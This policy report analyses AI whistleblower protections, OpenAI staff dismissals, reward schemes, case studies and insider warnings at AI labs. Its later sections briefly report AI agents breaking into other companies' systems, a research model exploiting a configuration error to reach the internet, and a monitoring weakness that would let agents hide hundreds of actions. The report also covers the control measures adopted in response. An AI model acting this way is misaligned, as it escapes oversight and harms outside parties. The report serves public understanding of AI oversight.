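OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026. Sayidali and colleagues, who support stronger whistleblower laws, write that the dismissal came within weeks of her objecting to a risky product and raising concerns about child safety. The product was "adult mode", which would have let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male employee, not because of the issues she had raised. She denies the accusation.

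The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had put adult mode on hold indefinitely. That doesn't show whether her objections influenced the decision or why the company dismissed her.

If California law applied, her protection would depend on what she said and to whom. Section 1102.5 could cover a warning to a superior that the product would break the law, but it would not cover an objection that the product was unwise or bad for the company's reputation. One relevant law is the state's companion chatbot statute, in force since January 2026, which requires operators to take steps to avoid showing sexually explicit images to users they know are minors. SB 53's protection for warnings of danger would almost certainly not apply, because an erotic chatbot doesn't fit the definition of catastrophic risk.

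If her report was protected, the next issue would be the discrimination complaint. A company has to take such complaints seriously, even when they concern an employee who has raised a safety concern. OpenAI's case would be stronger if the complaint came before her objections, if an independent investigator upheld it and if the company had dismissed others for similar conduct. It would be weaker if the complaint appeared only after she objected, or if the people who decided to dismiss her were also pushing for the launch. The complaint, the investigation file and her full objections are not public.

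Sayidali and colleagues say that almost no one could prove that their dismissal was retaliation. California's burden of proof makes this less difficult than it sounds. An employee who made a protected report has to show only that the report contributed to the dismissal, and the company must then produce strong evidence for its own explanation. This rule doesn't help employees whose objections the law didn't protect.

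### The October dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it later identified as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The newspaper said they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI told the Journal that its investigation found the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*, 2026).

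The researchers disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said the company had blamed his dismissal on how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, but that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI models, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust. These accounts come from *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

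Under either side's account, sharing information with METR would probably not have been a protected disclosure in California, even if everything the researchers shared was accurate and important to safety. METR is a private organisation, and none of SB 53, section 1102.5 and S. 1792 lists outside evaluators among the people who can receive a protected report. Section 1102.5 also exempts action against employees who breach trade secret confidentiality, although SB 53's own section has no such exception.

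The researchers would have a better claim if they had also warned managers or a government authority about a legal violation or a catastrophic danger, and if that warning had contributed to their dismissals. OpenAI would then have to show that it would have dismissed them anyway for mishandling information. The letter can't count as the warning, because they wrote it after the dismissals. As safety researchers, they may well be covered employees under SB 53.

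OpenAI's explanation for dismissing Korbak would be much weaker if it had authorised him to give METR the material in question. It would be stronger if he had permission to speak to METR but used an unapproved channel or sent files outside the agreed scope. The facts could differ for each researcher, and Chan's report gives no details of what Wang allegedly did. The result could also depend on location, since British law treats a disclosure to an outsider as one to the employer if the worker follows a procedure that the employer has authorised.

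OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three shared or which rules each of them broke. The public also doesn't know what warnings they had given inside the company, who decided to dismiss them, or what the decision-makers knew. Records of how OpenAI treated other employees who broke the same rules would be especially useful because, according to Justia, the Supreme Court in *Murray* described the test as whether the employer would have done the same to an otherwise identical employee who had made no protected report.

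## Evidence from other industries

Employees have barely begun to use the new AI whistleblower laws, so most evidence on how well such laws work comes from finance, health care and other industries with longer records. Researchers there have studied whether protecting and paying whistleblowers leads more people to report, and whether companies behave better afterwards, which does not necessarily follow from more reporting.

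### Does protection make people report?

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. The researchers started from shareholder lawsuits, removed those that looked frivolous, and searched about 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed each fraud. Employees did so in 17% of cases, ahead of auditors (10%) and the SEC (7%). Employees come across evidence in their ordinary work that outside investigators have to look for.

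The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned retaliation against employees of listed companies who report fraud. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the ban affected how often employees exposed frauds, but their sample ended only two years after the Act passed, so a slow effect would not have shown up. Employees had reason to doubt the new protection, though. Only 17 whistleblowers in the study were publicly named, and 82% of them said that they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their responsibilities change significantly.

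Employees may also stay silent because they expect nobody to act. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026), a theoretical paper on Britain's National Health Service, expresses the decision as a threshold. An employee reports only if the chance that the organisation will uphold the concern is greater than

(*P* + *c*) / (*B* + *P*)

where *B* is the employee's benefit if the organisation upholds the concern, *P* is the punishment if it doesn't, and *c* is the cost of reporting in either case. If *B* is 100, *P* is 60 and *c* is 20, the threshold is 50%. A law that cuts the punishment to 20 lowers the threshold to 33%, so an employee who sees a 40% chance of success will now speak.

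However, if the organisation rejects every concern, the additional reports lead to no more investigations. The paper therefore recommends judging a policy by the number of validated investigations, not the number of reports. Taken literally, the formula implies that people who are certain of rejection will stay silent if reporting has any downside for them, so the additional reports would have to come from people who overestimate the chance that their concern will be accepted.

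Publicising enforcement can encourage whistleblowing without any change in the law. *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) studied the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety agency. OSHA used a cutoff to decide which violations to publicise, so the study could compare otherwise similar cases. After a press release, whistleblower tips rose by about 15% at nearby facilities in the same industry. The increase was larger when the release mentioned OSHA's whistleblower programme or misconduct that a whistleblower had reported.

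California's attorney general could try the same approach by publicising a case in which an employee's report led to action. But there are so few frontier developers that even a short description might identify the employee.

### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026) studied what motivates individual whistleblowers in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*. They drew 30 cases at random from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American non-profit that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, with intelligence and energy the most common. For each case, they used interviews, news reports and academic work to fill in 58 fields on the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing, the reporting route and the apparent motives. Where the sources left a field unclear for some cases,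 they gave a range.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Insiders at the organisation responsible | At least 90% |
| At least partly moral motive | At least 87% |
| Grudge among the motives | At least 33% |
| Financial motive | 27% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Harm to career | 43–57% |
| Benefit to career | 17–30% |
| Fear of retaliation as a deterrent | 43–83% |
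| Doubt that anyone would act as a deterrent | 40–83% |

Half of the whistleblowers first went to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% had gone outside it by their final report. This supports the decision in California and Illinois to protect reports to the state without requiring an internal report first. At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the problem. In the 19 cases of continuing wrongdoing with a known end date, the median duration was three years.

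Beri and Baker recommend a central office for AI whistleblowers. It would pay whistleblowers a large share of the penalties that result from their reports, and the penalties would be high enough to cancel the gain from breaking the law. They also recommend banning retaliation, offering witness protection to people facing violent threats, accepting anonymous tips and protecting the office's computers from intruders. The office would need publicity, enough staff to process tips, and signs of its effectiveness, such as endorsements from officials and industry leaders. Finally, they recommend an advice service that could help employees work out whether they have reasonable cause for their belief. This would be particularly useful under SB 53, where an employee must judge whether a danger meets a complicated definition.

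The sample can't show that these measures would work, because it contains only people whose reports succeeded and became famous. It leaves out employees who stayed silent and those whose reports were ignored. Beri and Baker acknowledge this and say it partly explains why so few people in the sample sought anonymity, since journalists can tell a better story about a named person. Their case for rewards also relies mainly on other research, because only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them.

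The finding on moral motives has some outside support. Beri and Baker cite *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, a 2010 study of 26 people whose leading motives were integrity, justice and altruism, even though a reward was available. Half of them reported stress-related health problems.

### How reward schemes work

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases where the sanctions exceed $1 million, according to its *FY25 Annual Whistleblower Report*. The agency decides whether to bring a case. In the year to September 2026, it made 65 awards totalling more than $158 million (about $2.4 million on average), up from 48 awards and $60 million the year before (Smoak, 2026, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*). An employee of an AI company could already qualify by reporting that the company had deceived investors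 about the safety of its models, if the SEC imposed a large enough penalty.

The False Claims Act gives whistleblowers more control by letting a private person sue a company for defrauding the federal government. It dates from 1863, when suppliers were cheating the Union Army. The case stays secret while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to join. A company that loses can owe three times the amount of the fraud. The whistleblower receives 15% to 25% of the recovery if the department joins and 25% to 30% if it doesn't.

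The False Claims Act could apply to an AI developer with a government contract. If the developer falsely told the Defense Department that a model had passed a safety test required by the contract, and the department lost $20 million as a result, the developer could owe $60 million. An employee who sued over the false claim would receive $9 million to $15 million of that if the government joined the lawsuit. The Act would not cover the same lie told to ordinary customers.

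### Do rewards produce more reports, or only weaker ones?

Some evidence from the health care industry suggests that financial rewards encourage employees to expose fraud. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. The government pays for much of American health care, so False Claims Act rewards are more often available there. The gap remained after they controlled for other differences between industries.

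*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) examines more than 5,000 False Claims Act lawsuits from 1994 to 2012. During that period, three appeals-court decisions raised the potential payment to whistleblowers in some parts of the country but not others. Courts in the affected areas received 6.9% more lawsuits than they otherwise would have. Because rewards already existed everywhere, this figure measures the effect of raising a reward, and introducing one could have a larger effect.

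Critics expect the additional reports to be poor. David Ogden, a former Justice Department official who now defends companies in these cases, told PBS in *Whistleblowers win with False Claims Act, but does it actually deter fraud?* that large payments attract people with marginal or frivolous claims. In his view, so many of the lawsuits lack merit that the great majority end in dismissal or withdrawal.

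Dey and colleagues found that after payments to whistleblowers rose, the Justice Department investigated the average case for 36.5% longer. The share of cases it joined and the share that ended in settlement each rose by about 3%. Both shares should have fallen if most of the new lawsuits had been worthless. Employees were also no less likely to report internally before suing. An earlier version of the fraud study by Dyck and colleagues (2007) likewise found that rewards helped to expose fraud without increasing frivolous suits.

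Under the False Claims Act, a whistleblower must find a lawyer willing to take the case, and lawyers who are paid only if they win have good reason to refuse a weak one. A simple tip line lacks this filter, and the SEC has to do more of the sorting itself. Beri and Baker note that the SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal year 2024 and made 47 awards. Most awards relate to older tips, so the ratio is not a success rate, but the number of tips gives an idea of how much the staff must read.

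An AI programme would probably attract far fewer tips, though each could take more expertise to assess than a tip about a false invoice. *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, which models these schemes mathematically, recommends that when the risk of retaliation is severe, larger rewards be paired with tougher penalties for fraudulent reports. Lawmakers would have to restrict those penalties to deliberate lies, or an honest tester with incomplete results might say nothing.

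Payment might also weaken the moral motives that Beri and Baker found in most of their cases. They describe the experimental evidence as conflicting but conclude that the benefits of rewards probably outweigh the drawbacks. Officials who run reward schemes tend to agree. According to JD Supra's *Special Delivery*, a Justice Department official said in January 2026 that its new antitrust rewards had had a "massive effect" on the number of cases. This claim deserves less weight than the court study because the official was assessing the department's own programme.

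### What whistleblowing costs the average worker

Dey and colleagues also followed up to 1,168 whistleblowers and compared them with coworkers of the same gender and a similar age who had held similar jobs. The whistleblowers' annual income was $5,500 to $6,500 (7% to 9%) lower one, five and ten years after the lawsuit. Their expected reward was about $140,000, enough to cover an annual loss of $6,500 for more than 21 years.

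This finding is more encouraging than the fraud study's 82%, but the income figures are based on the neighbourhoods where people lived. A whistleblower who lost half their salary and stayed in the same house would appear to have lost no income. More than a third of the employees said in their lawsuits that the company had fired them, and only 21% reported no retaliation.

The comparison also applies poorly to frontier AI companies. The dismissed employee in the earlier example lost $900,000 a year in pay and shares, so an award of $140,000 would replace about eight weeks of income.

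### Do companies change their conduct?

Wilde's *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* compared companies that had faced an employee's allegation with similar companies that had not. Financial misreporting and aggressive tax practices fell significantly at the accused companies and remained lower for at least two years after the year of the allegation. The sample was 317 large listed companies whose employees had filed retaliation complaints with OSHA between 2003 and 2010 (Newswise, *Whistleblowers Make a Difference*). POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct* notes that the sample left out employees who never filed a retaliation complaint. A company that quietly fixed a problem and kept the employee would not appear in it.

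Rewards may also deter companies that no employee has accused. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee studied more than 1,800 companies before and after Congress created the SEC's programme in 2010. Some of these companies served as a comparison group because they already faced state laws that paid whistleblowers for exposing securities fraud affecting public pension funds. Berger and Lee concluded that the federal programme had reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12% to 22% (Chicago Booth, *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work*). They estimated that likelihood with a score calculated from financial statements and did not count actual frauds.

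The largest estimate comes from *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (Leder-Luis, 2023), which examined four groups of successful lawsuits over fraud against Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people. It compared spending on the disputed treatments with spending on similar treatments that the lawsuits did not affect. The lawsuits produced $1.9 billion in settlements and saved Medicare an estimated $18.9 billion in their first five years. A separate analysis of one spinal procedure found no sign that the reduced spending had harmed patients. Leder-Luis chose some of the largest successful cases, so the average lawsuit probably saves much less.

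All three studies concern money, and financial records let researchers compare many companies over many years. No similar study could yet show whether whistleblowers reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, because there are only a few frontier developers and the harm may have no precedent. The financial results still support the idea that managers become more careful when they expect someone to report them.

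### What a share of a $1 million fine would pay

None of the AI laws offers whistleblowers a reward. If California paid them the SEC's 10% to 30% of fines, the maximum fine of $1 million for one violation of SB 53 would bring an award of $100,000 to $300,000. Under the SEC's rules, that fine would bring no award, because awards require sanctions of more than $1 million.

The highest possible award, $300,000, would replace four months of income for the employee who earned $900,000 a year in pay and shares. Someone who saw a one-in-five chance of a fine would value that award at $60,000. California would have to impose six maximum fines and pay out the full 30% of each to cover the $1.8 million the employee lost in two years without work.

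The bigger problem is that the reward depends on a violation. In the earlier example, delaying a model for two months removed $500 million in expected harm. An employee whose warning persuaded executives to delay would receive nothing, because the company would have broken no rule and would owe no fine. The same employee could earn $300,000 by waiting to report until the company launched the model in breach of its framework.

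Leder-Luis describes a milder version of this problem in Medicare, where whistleblowers receive a share of the recovered money but nothing for the fraud they deter. Awards of 15% to 30% on the $1.9 billion in settlements would total $285 million to $570 million, or 1.5% to 3% of the estimated savings. Those awards were still enough to motivate lawsuits because the frauds were so large. SB 53's fines are too small for the same percentages to have much effect.

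Higher fines would increase the reward but wouldn't remove the incentive to wait. A state could instead pay a fixed amount for information that leads a company or regulator to correct a serious danger, whether or not anyone broke the law. Officials would need to judge how serious the danger had been without a fine or an accident to base that judgment on. Replacing the lost income of employees who suffer retaliation would be easier to administer and would give nobody a reason to delay a warning.

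### Ranbaxy's medicines

Dinesh Thakur's case involved both a whistleblower reward and a regulator that could block a product. In 2004, his manager at Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic medicines, asked him to check the data the company had given to regulators. He found that staff had invented test results for many products. Generic drug makers benefit from moving quickly because the first company to apply to sell a generic drug in the United States can win 180 days with little competition.

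The manager presented the findings to a committee of directors in late 2004 and left the company soon afterwards. Thakur resigned in 2005 and that August wrote to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) under a false name. In 2007 he sued under the False Claims Act, which applied because government programmes had bought the drugs.

The FDA inspected a Ranbaxy factory in early 2006 but did not block imports until September 2008, three years after Thakur's first message. The ban covered more than 30 medicines from two factories. The rest of the business stayed open, and in November 2011 the FDA approved Ranbaxy's generic version of Lipitor, a best-selling cholesterol drug, from a different factory.

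In May 2013, Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to federal crimes, and the company agreed to pay $500 million in criminal and civil penalties. Thakur received about $48.6 million, nearly eight years after he wrote to the FDA. A ban on retaliation would have done little for him in those years because he had already resigned.

In 2012, Congress strengthened drug inspections by making generic manufacturers pay fees that fund them and letting the FDA treat medicines as illegal if their factory delays or refuses an inspection. The Ranbaxy case was one reason. Another was that contaminated heparin, a blood thinner, had been linked to dozens of American deaths in 2007 and 2008.

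### Boeing's 737 MAX

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more efficient Airbus model. It told airlines that pilots of older 737s would not need expensive simulator training, and it promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if regulators required that training. Any design change that made the aircraft seem new to pilots therefore threatened the business case.

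One new feature of the Boeing 737 MAX was MCAS, software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether a fault in a single sensor could trigger it. Boeing kept a design that relied on one sensor at a time. In 2019, after both crashes, another engineer, Curtis Ewbank, complained internally that managers had rejected a system for detecting false airspeed readings because of its cost and possible effect on pilot training. He accepted that nobody could be sure the system would have prevented the crashes.

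The early objections to the Boeing 737 MAX stayed inside the company. The House transportation committee investigated the aircraft and reported in 2020 that employees whom Boeing paid to do certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had sometimes failed to pass safety concerns to the agency.

A faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, and the crash killed 189 people. The FAA then estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem, but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crash killed another 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, more than three years after the engineer's question.

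In November 2020, the FAA cleared the MAX to fly again with software that compares two sensors, and required simulator training for its pilots. Boeing had already put the cost of the crisis at more than $18 billion by January of that year. The company would have been far better off listening to the engineer, which suggests that a company may not act on a report even when doing so would serve its interests.

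In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It explicitly extended the aviation whistleblower law, which had focused on airlines and their contractors, to employees of aircraft manufacturers. It also barred managers from interfering with employees doing certification work for the FAA, and required manufacturers to give the agency more information about safety-critical systems.

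### What carries over to AI

An employee at an AI company who discovers an invented test result is in much the same position as Thakur. The employee can compare the company's claim with its records, and a regulator can check that comparison without deciding how dangerous the model is. SB 53's ban on misleading safety claims is well suited to such cases.

A tester who thinks a safeguard is too weak is in a position closer to the Boeing engineer's. Managers can reply that the risk is acceptable, and they may be sincere. Aviation regulators can judge such a dispute using decades of failure data and detailed design standards. AI regulators have neither, so they are more likely to accept the company's view until something goes wrong. AI companies also do most of their own safety testing, much as Boeing's employees did certification work, and the testers depend on the company for their pay.

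The biggest difference between these industries and AI is what a regulator can do once it believes a report. The FDA could stop Ranbaxy's medicines at the border, and the FAA could ground every MAX in the country. No American agency has an equivalent power over a frontier model, although the European Commission does within the EU. A regulator with this power may not use it even when the evidence is clear, as the FAA showed when it didn't ground the MAX after the first crash.

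An AI model that runs on a company's own servers is easier to withdraw than a medicine or an aircraft, because the company can switch it off. Ranbaxy's pills, by contrast, were already in people's homes. A model with public weights is harder to recall than a medicine or an aircraft.

The speed of AI development also makes it harder to regulate AI companies through whistleblower reports. The FDA took three years to block Ranbaxy's imports. In that time, an AI company could release and retire several generations of models. Such a slow investigation might lead to a penalty for a past release and deter the next one, but it would come too late to change the decision the employee had warned about.

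## What warnings from insiders have changed at AI companies

Since 2024, staff at AI companies have published open letters, essays and resignation posts warning about the technology they help build. Some companies changed their practices afterwards, and OpenAI twice paused training of its most capable models in 2026. But most of that year's warnings came within weeks of serious security incidents, so a change that followed a warning may have had another cause.

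### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories revealed no test results and did not object to any particular release. They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems, have only weak duties to share this knowledge with governments, and use confidentiality agreements to keep staff quiet.

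American whistleblower law gave the signatories little protection because they addressed the public and did not allege a violation. They asked companies to make four commitments.

| Request | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Don't forbid criticism about risks or threaten vested equity because of it | Partial. OpenAI and Anthropic dropped non-disparagement clauses from their standard exit terms. California and Illinois forbid contracts that block protected reports, but not contracts that block public criticism |
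| Offer a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Partial. Both states require large developers to run an anonymous internal channel and share reports with directors, but not to offer a route to independent experts |
| Support a culture of open criticism | Mixed. Some current staff criticise their industry by name, but OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October in a dispute over information shared with outsiders |
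| Don't retaliate against staff who publish confidential information after other routes fail | Little progress in the United States. EU law protects some of these disclosures |

OpenAI released former employees from their non-disparagement promises after press coverage of its exit agreements. This was 12 days before the letter appeared, so the letter's publication did not prompt the decision. Anthropic announced its own change in July 2024, after the letter, which may have contributed to it.

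The letter may also have encouraged OpenAI to publish its first whistleblowing policy four months later, although by then the company also faced a complaint to the SEC. The signatories had wanted staff to be able to verify that a reporting channel was anonymous. OpenAI says it can't use its hotline's metadata to identify people, but employees can't verify this.

In return for the fourth commitment, the signatories accepted that staff should first use an anonymous process, once an adequate one existed. A company could argue that California's channels now meet this condition. Employees could reply that the signatories also asked for access to independent experts, and that directors might not see an internal report until months after a launch.

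The letter probably influenced lawmakers more than companies. SB 53 and the federal whistleblower bill S. 1792 both address the signatories' complaint that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, and Sayidali and colleagues cite the letter in their case for federal protection. But the scandal over exit agreements had broken only weeks earlier and showed lawmakers much the same problem, so the letter was probably one influence among several.

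### "Pacing the Frontier"

The second letter, published on 28 July 2026, had far more support. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) counted 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, on a copy of the list made that day. The total had passed 1,300 by 4 August, when New Jersey congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed the letter in *STATEMENT* (2026).

The signatories asked the US government to help develop tools for slowing automated AI development if that became necessary. The Decoder notes that they did not ask for a pause and did not agree on everything. Their main argument was that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

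The letter also differed from the 2024 one in who signed it. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included senior executives. Anthropic's chief executive was among them. A junior researcher takes less risk in signing a letter that the boss has also signed. Even so, almost a quarter of the people on the first day's list withheld their names.

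The letter would probably not have counted as a protected report of danger under SB 53. The signatories wrote to the federal government, which can receive protected reports, but they described a risk from the whole industry. That is closer to the general predictions on which Teresa Chambers lost than to a warning about a particular model.

OpenAI endorsed the letter, but its statement, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, placed the need to slow down "at some point in the future". Anthropic had already called for a coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act introduced their bill five days before the letter. The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies' systems, and Gottheimer cited both the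 warnings from staff and the recent incidents as reasons for new rules. The letter's influence is therefore hard to separate from that of the incidents.

The signatories identified a problem that an individual report can't fix. In the earlier example, a two-month delay would cost the company $300 million, three times the $100 million in expected losses it would prevent. Much of that cost comes from customers who would leave for rivals. If a coordinated pause made rivals wait too and cut the cost to $90 million, the company would be better off delaying, even if it learned nothing new about the model.

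### Two resignations in autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had trained AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in early September 2026. In a post on X, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff did not grasp how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were racing to build powerful AI first.

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared that it would in future, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip steps in oversight.

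Axios called him a whistleblower, which fits the everyday meaning. But his post would almost certainly not count as a protected disclosure under SB 53, because he addressed the public and objected to a race that breaks no law. A private report to the attorney general would have had a similar problem, since he had no skipped test or misleading statement to report.

The best-known replies from Anthropic came from two employees who largely agreed with the researcher who resigned. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees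 tend to be more worried, and that companies continue partly because of commercial pressure. Marks was speaking personally, not stating company policy.

David Robinson's criticism concerned release decisions more directly. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that OpenAI was rushing from one launch to the next with too little room for care, and that frontier labs need the rigour of a nuclear plant.

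Robinson mainly criticised what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a model, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as models become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures, but this does not answer his objection to relying on improvements made after something goes wrong.

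SB 53 would have protected a complaint from Robinson that one of the launch reports published since January misled the public about catastrophic risk, but it does not protect an essay arguing that a lawful way of releasing models is too dangerous.

Coxon's resignation may have had some effect on OpenAI. Within days, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, wrote that this more cautious position followed viral warnings, resignations and disclosures about security incidents. That order of events doesn't establish which of them persuaded Altman. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, which may have made slower development less costly.

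Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which would require them to describe material risks to investors. After Hubinger and Marks had published their views, Anthropic would have found it harder to leave the risk of catastrophe out of its prospectus. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a public listing would also protect staff who report fraud against shareholders.

### What caused OpenAI's pauses?

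OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August 2026. It stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its Astra models for two weeks. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the company attributed the pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources towards safety.

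Both resignations came after this pause, so neither can explain it. The July letter came three weeks before the pause, and Nolan wrote in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training "partly in response" to growing concern among staff and researchers. This is the most direct link to staff warnings in the press coverage, but Nolan names no source for it, and OpenAI did not cite the letter in its own explanation.

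The pause also had a limited effect on OpenAI's schedule. The company told reporters that on 28 August, ten days after the announcement, it began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. It released Astra in early September.

The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. The attention to Coxon's post, published less than two weeks before the pause began, may have made executives quicker to stop, but the incident alone is enough to explain the pause.

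OpenAI's later rules also look like a response to the incidents. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that under the procedure OpenAI published in November, models train without internet access, jobs stop automatically if monitoring detects a model reaching the internet, and staff can halt the output of research jobs within 35 seconds. These measures deal with models escaping their test environments, but do little about the pressure from rivals that worried the signatories in July or the pace of launches that worried Robinson.

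The same procedure requires a review before release, which is closer to what Robinson wanted, but OpenAI was already moving in that direction before he published his essay. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It also named aviation and nuclear power as industries with more rigorous safety cases than AI developers could yet produce. Robinson's essay appeared five days later, so it can't have prompted the document. He may have influenced OpenAI by making the same argument internally before he left, which the publication dates would not show.

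Outside evaluators prompted the best-documented changes. METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. No staff warning described above has left a comparable public record of a change to a model or its safeguards.

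Incidents are therefore the best-supported explanation for both pauses, though staff concern may also have contributed. The two are hard to separate because an incident changes what employees say to each other. WorldPing's *The Safety Reckoning Inside OpenAI*, a short summary of a WIRED investigation, reports that the Hugging Face attack raised questions among staff about the culture that led to it. Some of the worried insiders were also decision-makers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the July letter and wrote in early September that he favoured voluntary steps to slow development. If he argued for a pause in a private meeting, that was an insider warning that did not require a whistleblower law.

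Internal records could show whether a warning led to a pause. A July message from a safety researcher asking for a pause, with a reply from an executive agreeing to it, would be much stronger evidence than the order of public events. Such messages might become public if California obtains them in its lawsuit against OpenAI and the court releases them.

### Why the public may never hear about a successful report

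All of these warnings were public, whereas SB 53 protects confidential reports to managers and governments. The public can't yet tell how many employees have used those channels since January 2026, because the state exempts their reports from public records requests and the attorney general does not have to publish even combined figures until 2027.

No company in these cases is confirmed to have delayed, restricted or withdrawn a model because of an employee's protected report. OpenAI shelved "adult mode" after a safety executive had objected to it, but no public evidence establishes that the objection was the reason. OpenAI had delayed a model release over safety concerns by early October, according to Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). Those concerns could have come from an employee's warning, a bad test result or the September incident.

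A successful internal warning would often leave no public evidence. Suppose a tester tells a manager that a safety filter is failing, and the company takes three more weeks to repair it. The company has little reason to announce that its first tests missed the problem. The tester still has a job and a reason to stay anonymous, and there is no retaliation case, so there is no court record. Customers would notice only a three-week delay, and only if they knew the original release date.

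Warnings that change nothing are more likely to become public than those that succeed, because a dismissed employee may sue and a frustrated one may resign and talk to a journalist. In a hypothetical year, 20 employees report dangers before launches and 8 of them persuade their companies to change something. If the press learns of 6 of the 12 failures but only 1 of the 8 successes, the success rate among public cases will be 1 in 7, or 14%, when the rate among all cases is 40%.

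Because of this bias, the lack of confirmed successes is only weak evidence that reports don't work, though it is no evidence that they do. The attorney general's first annual report may show how many covered employees came forward, but SB 53 does not require it to record whether a company changed a release. That information would be useful, though the state might have to combine several years of cases to protect the people who reported, because there are so few frontier developers.

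### Should safety-minded staff leave?

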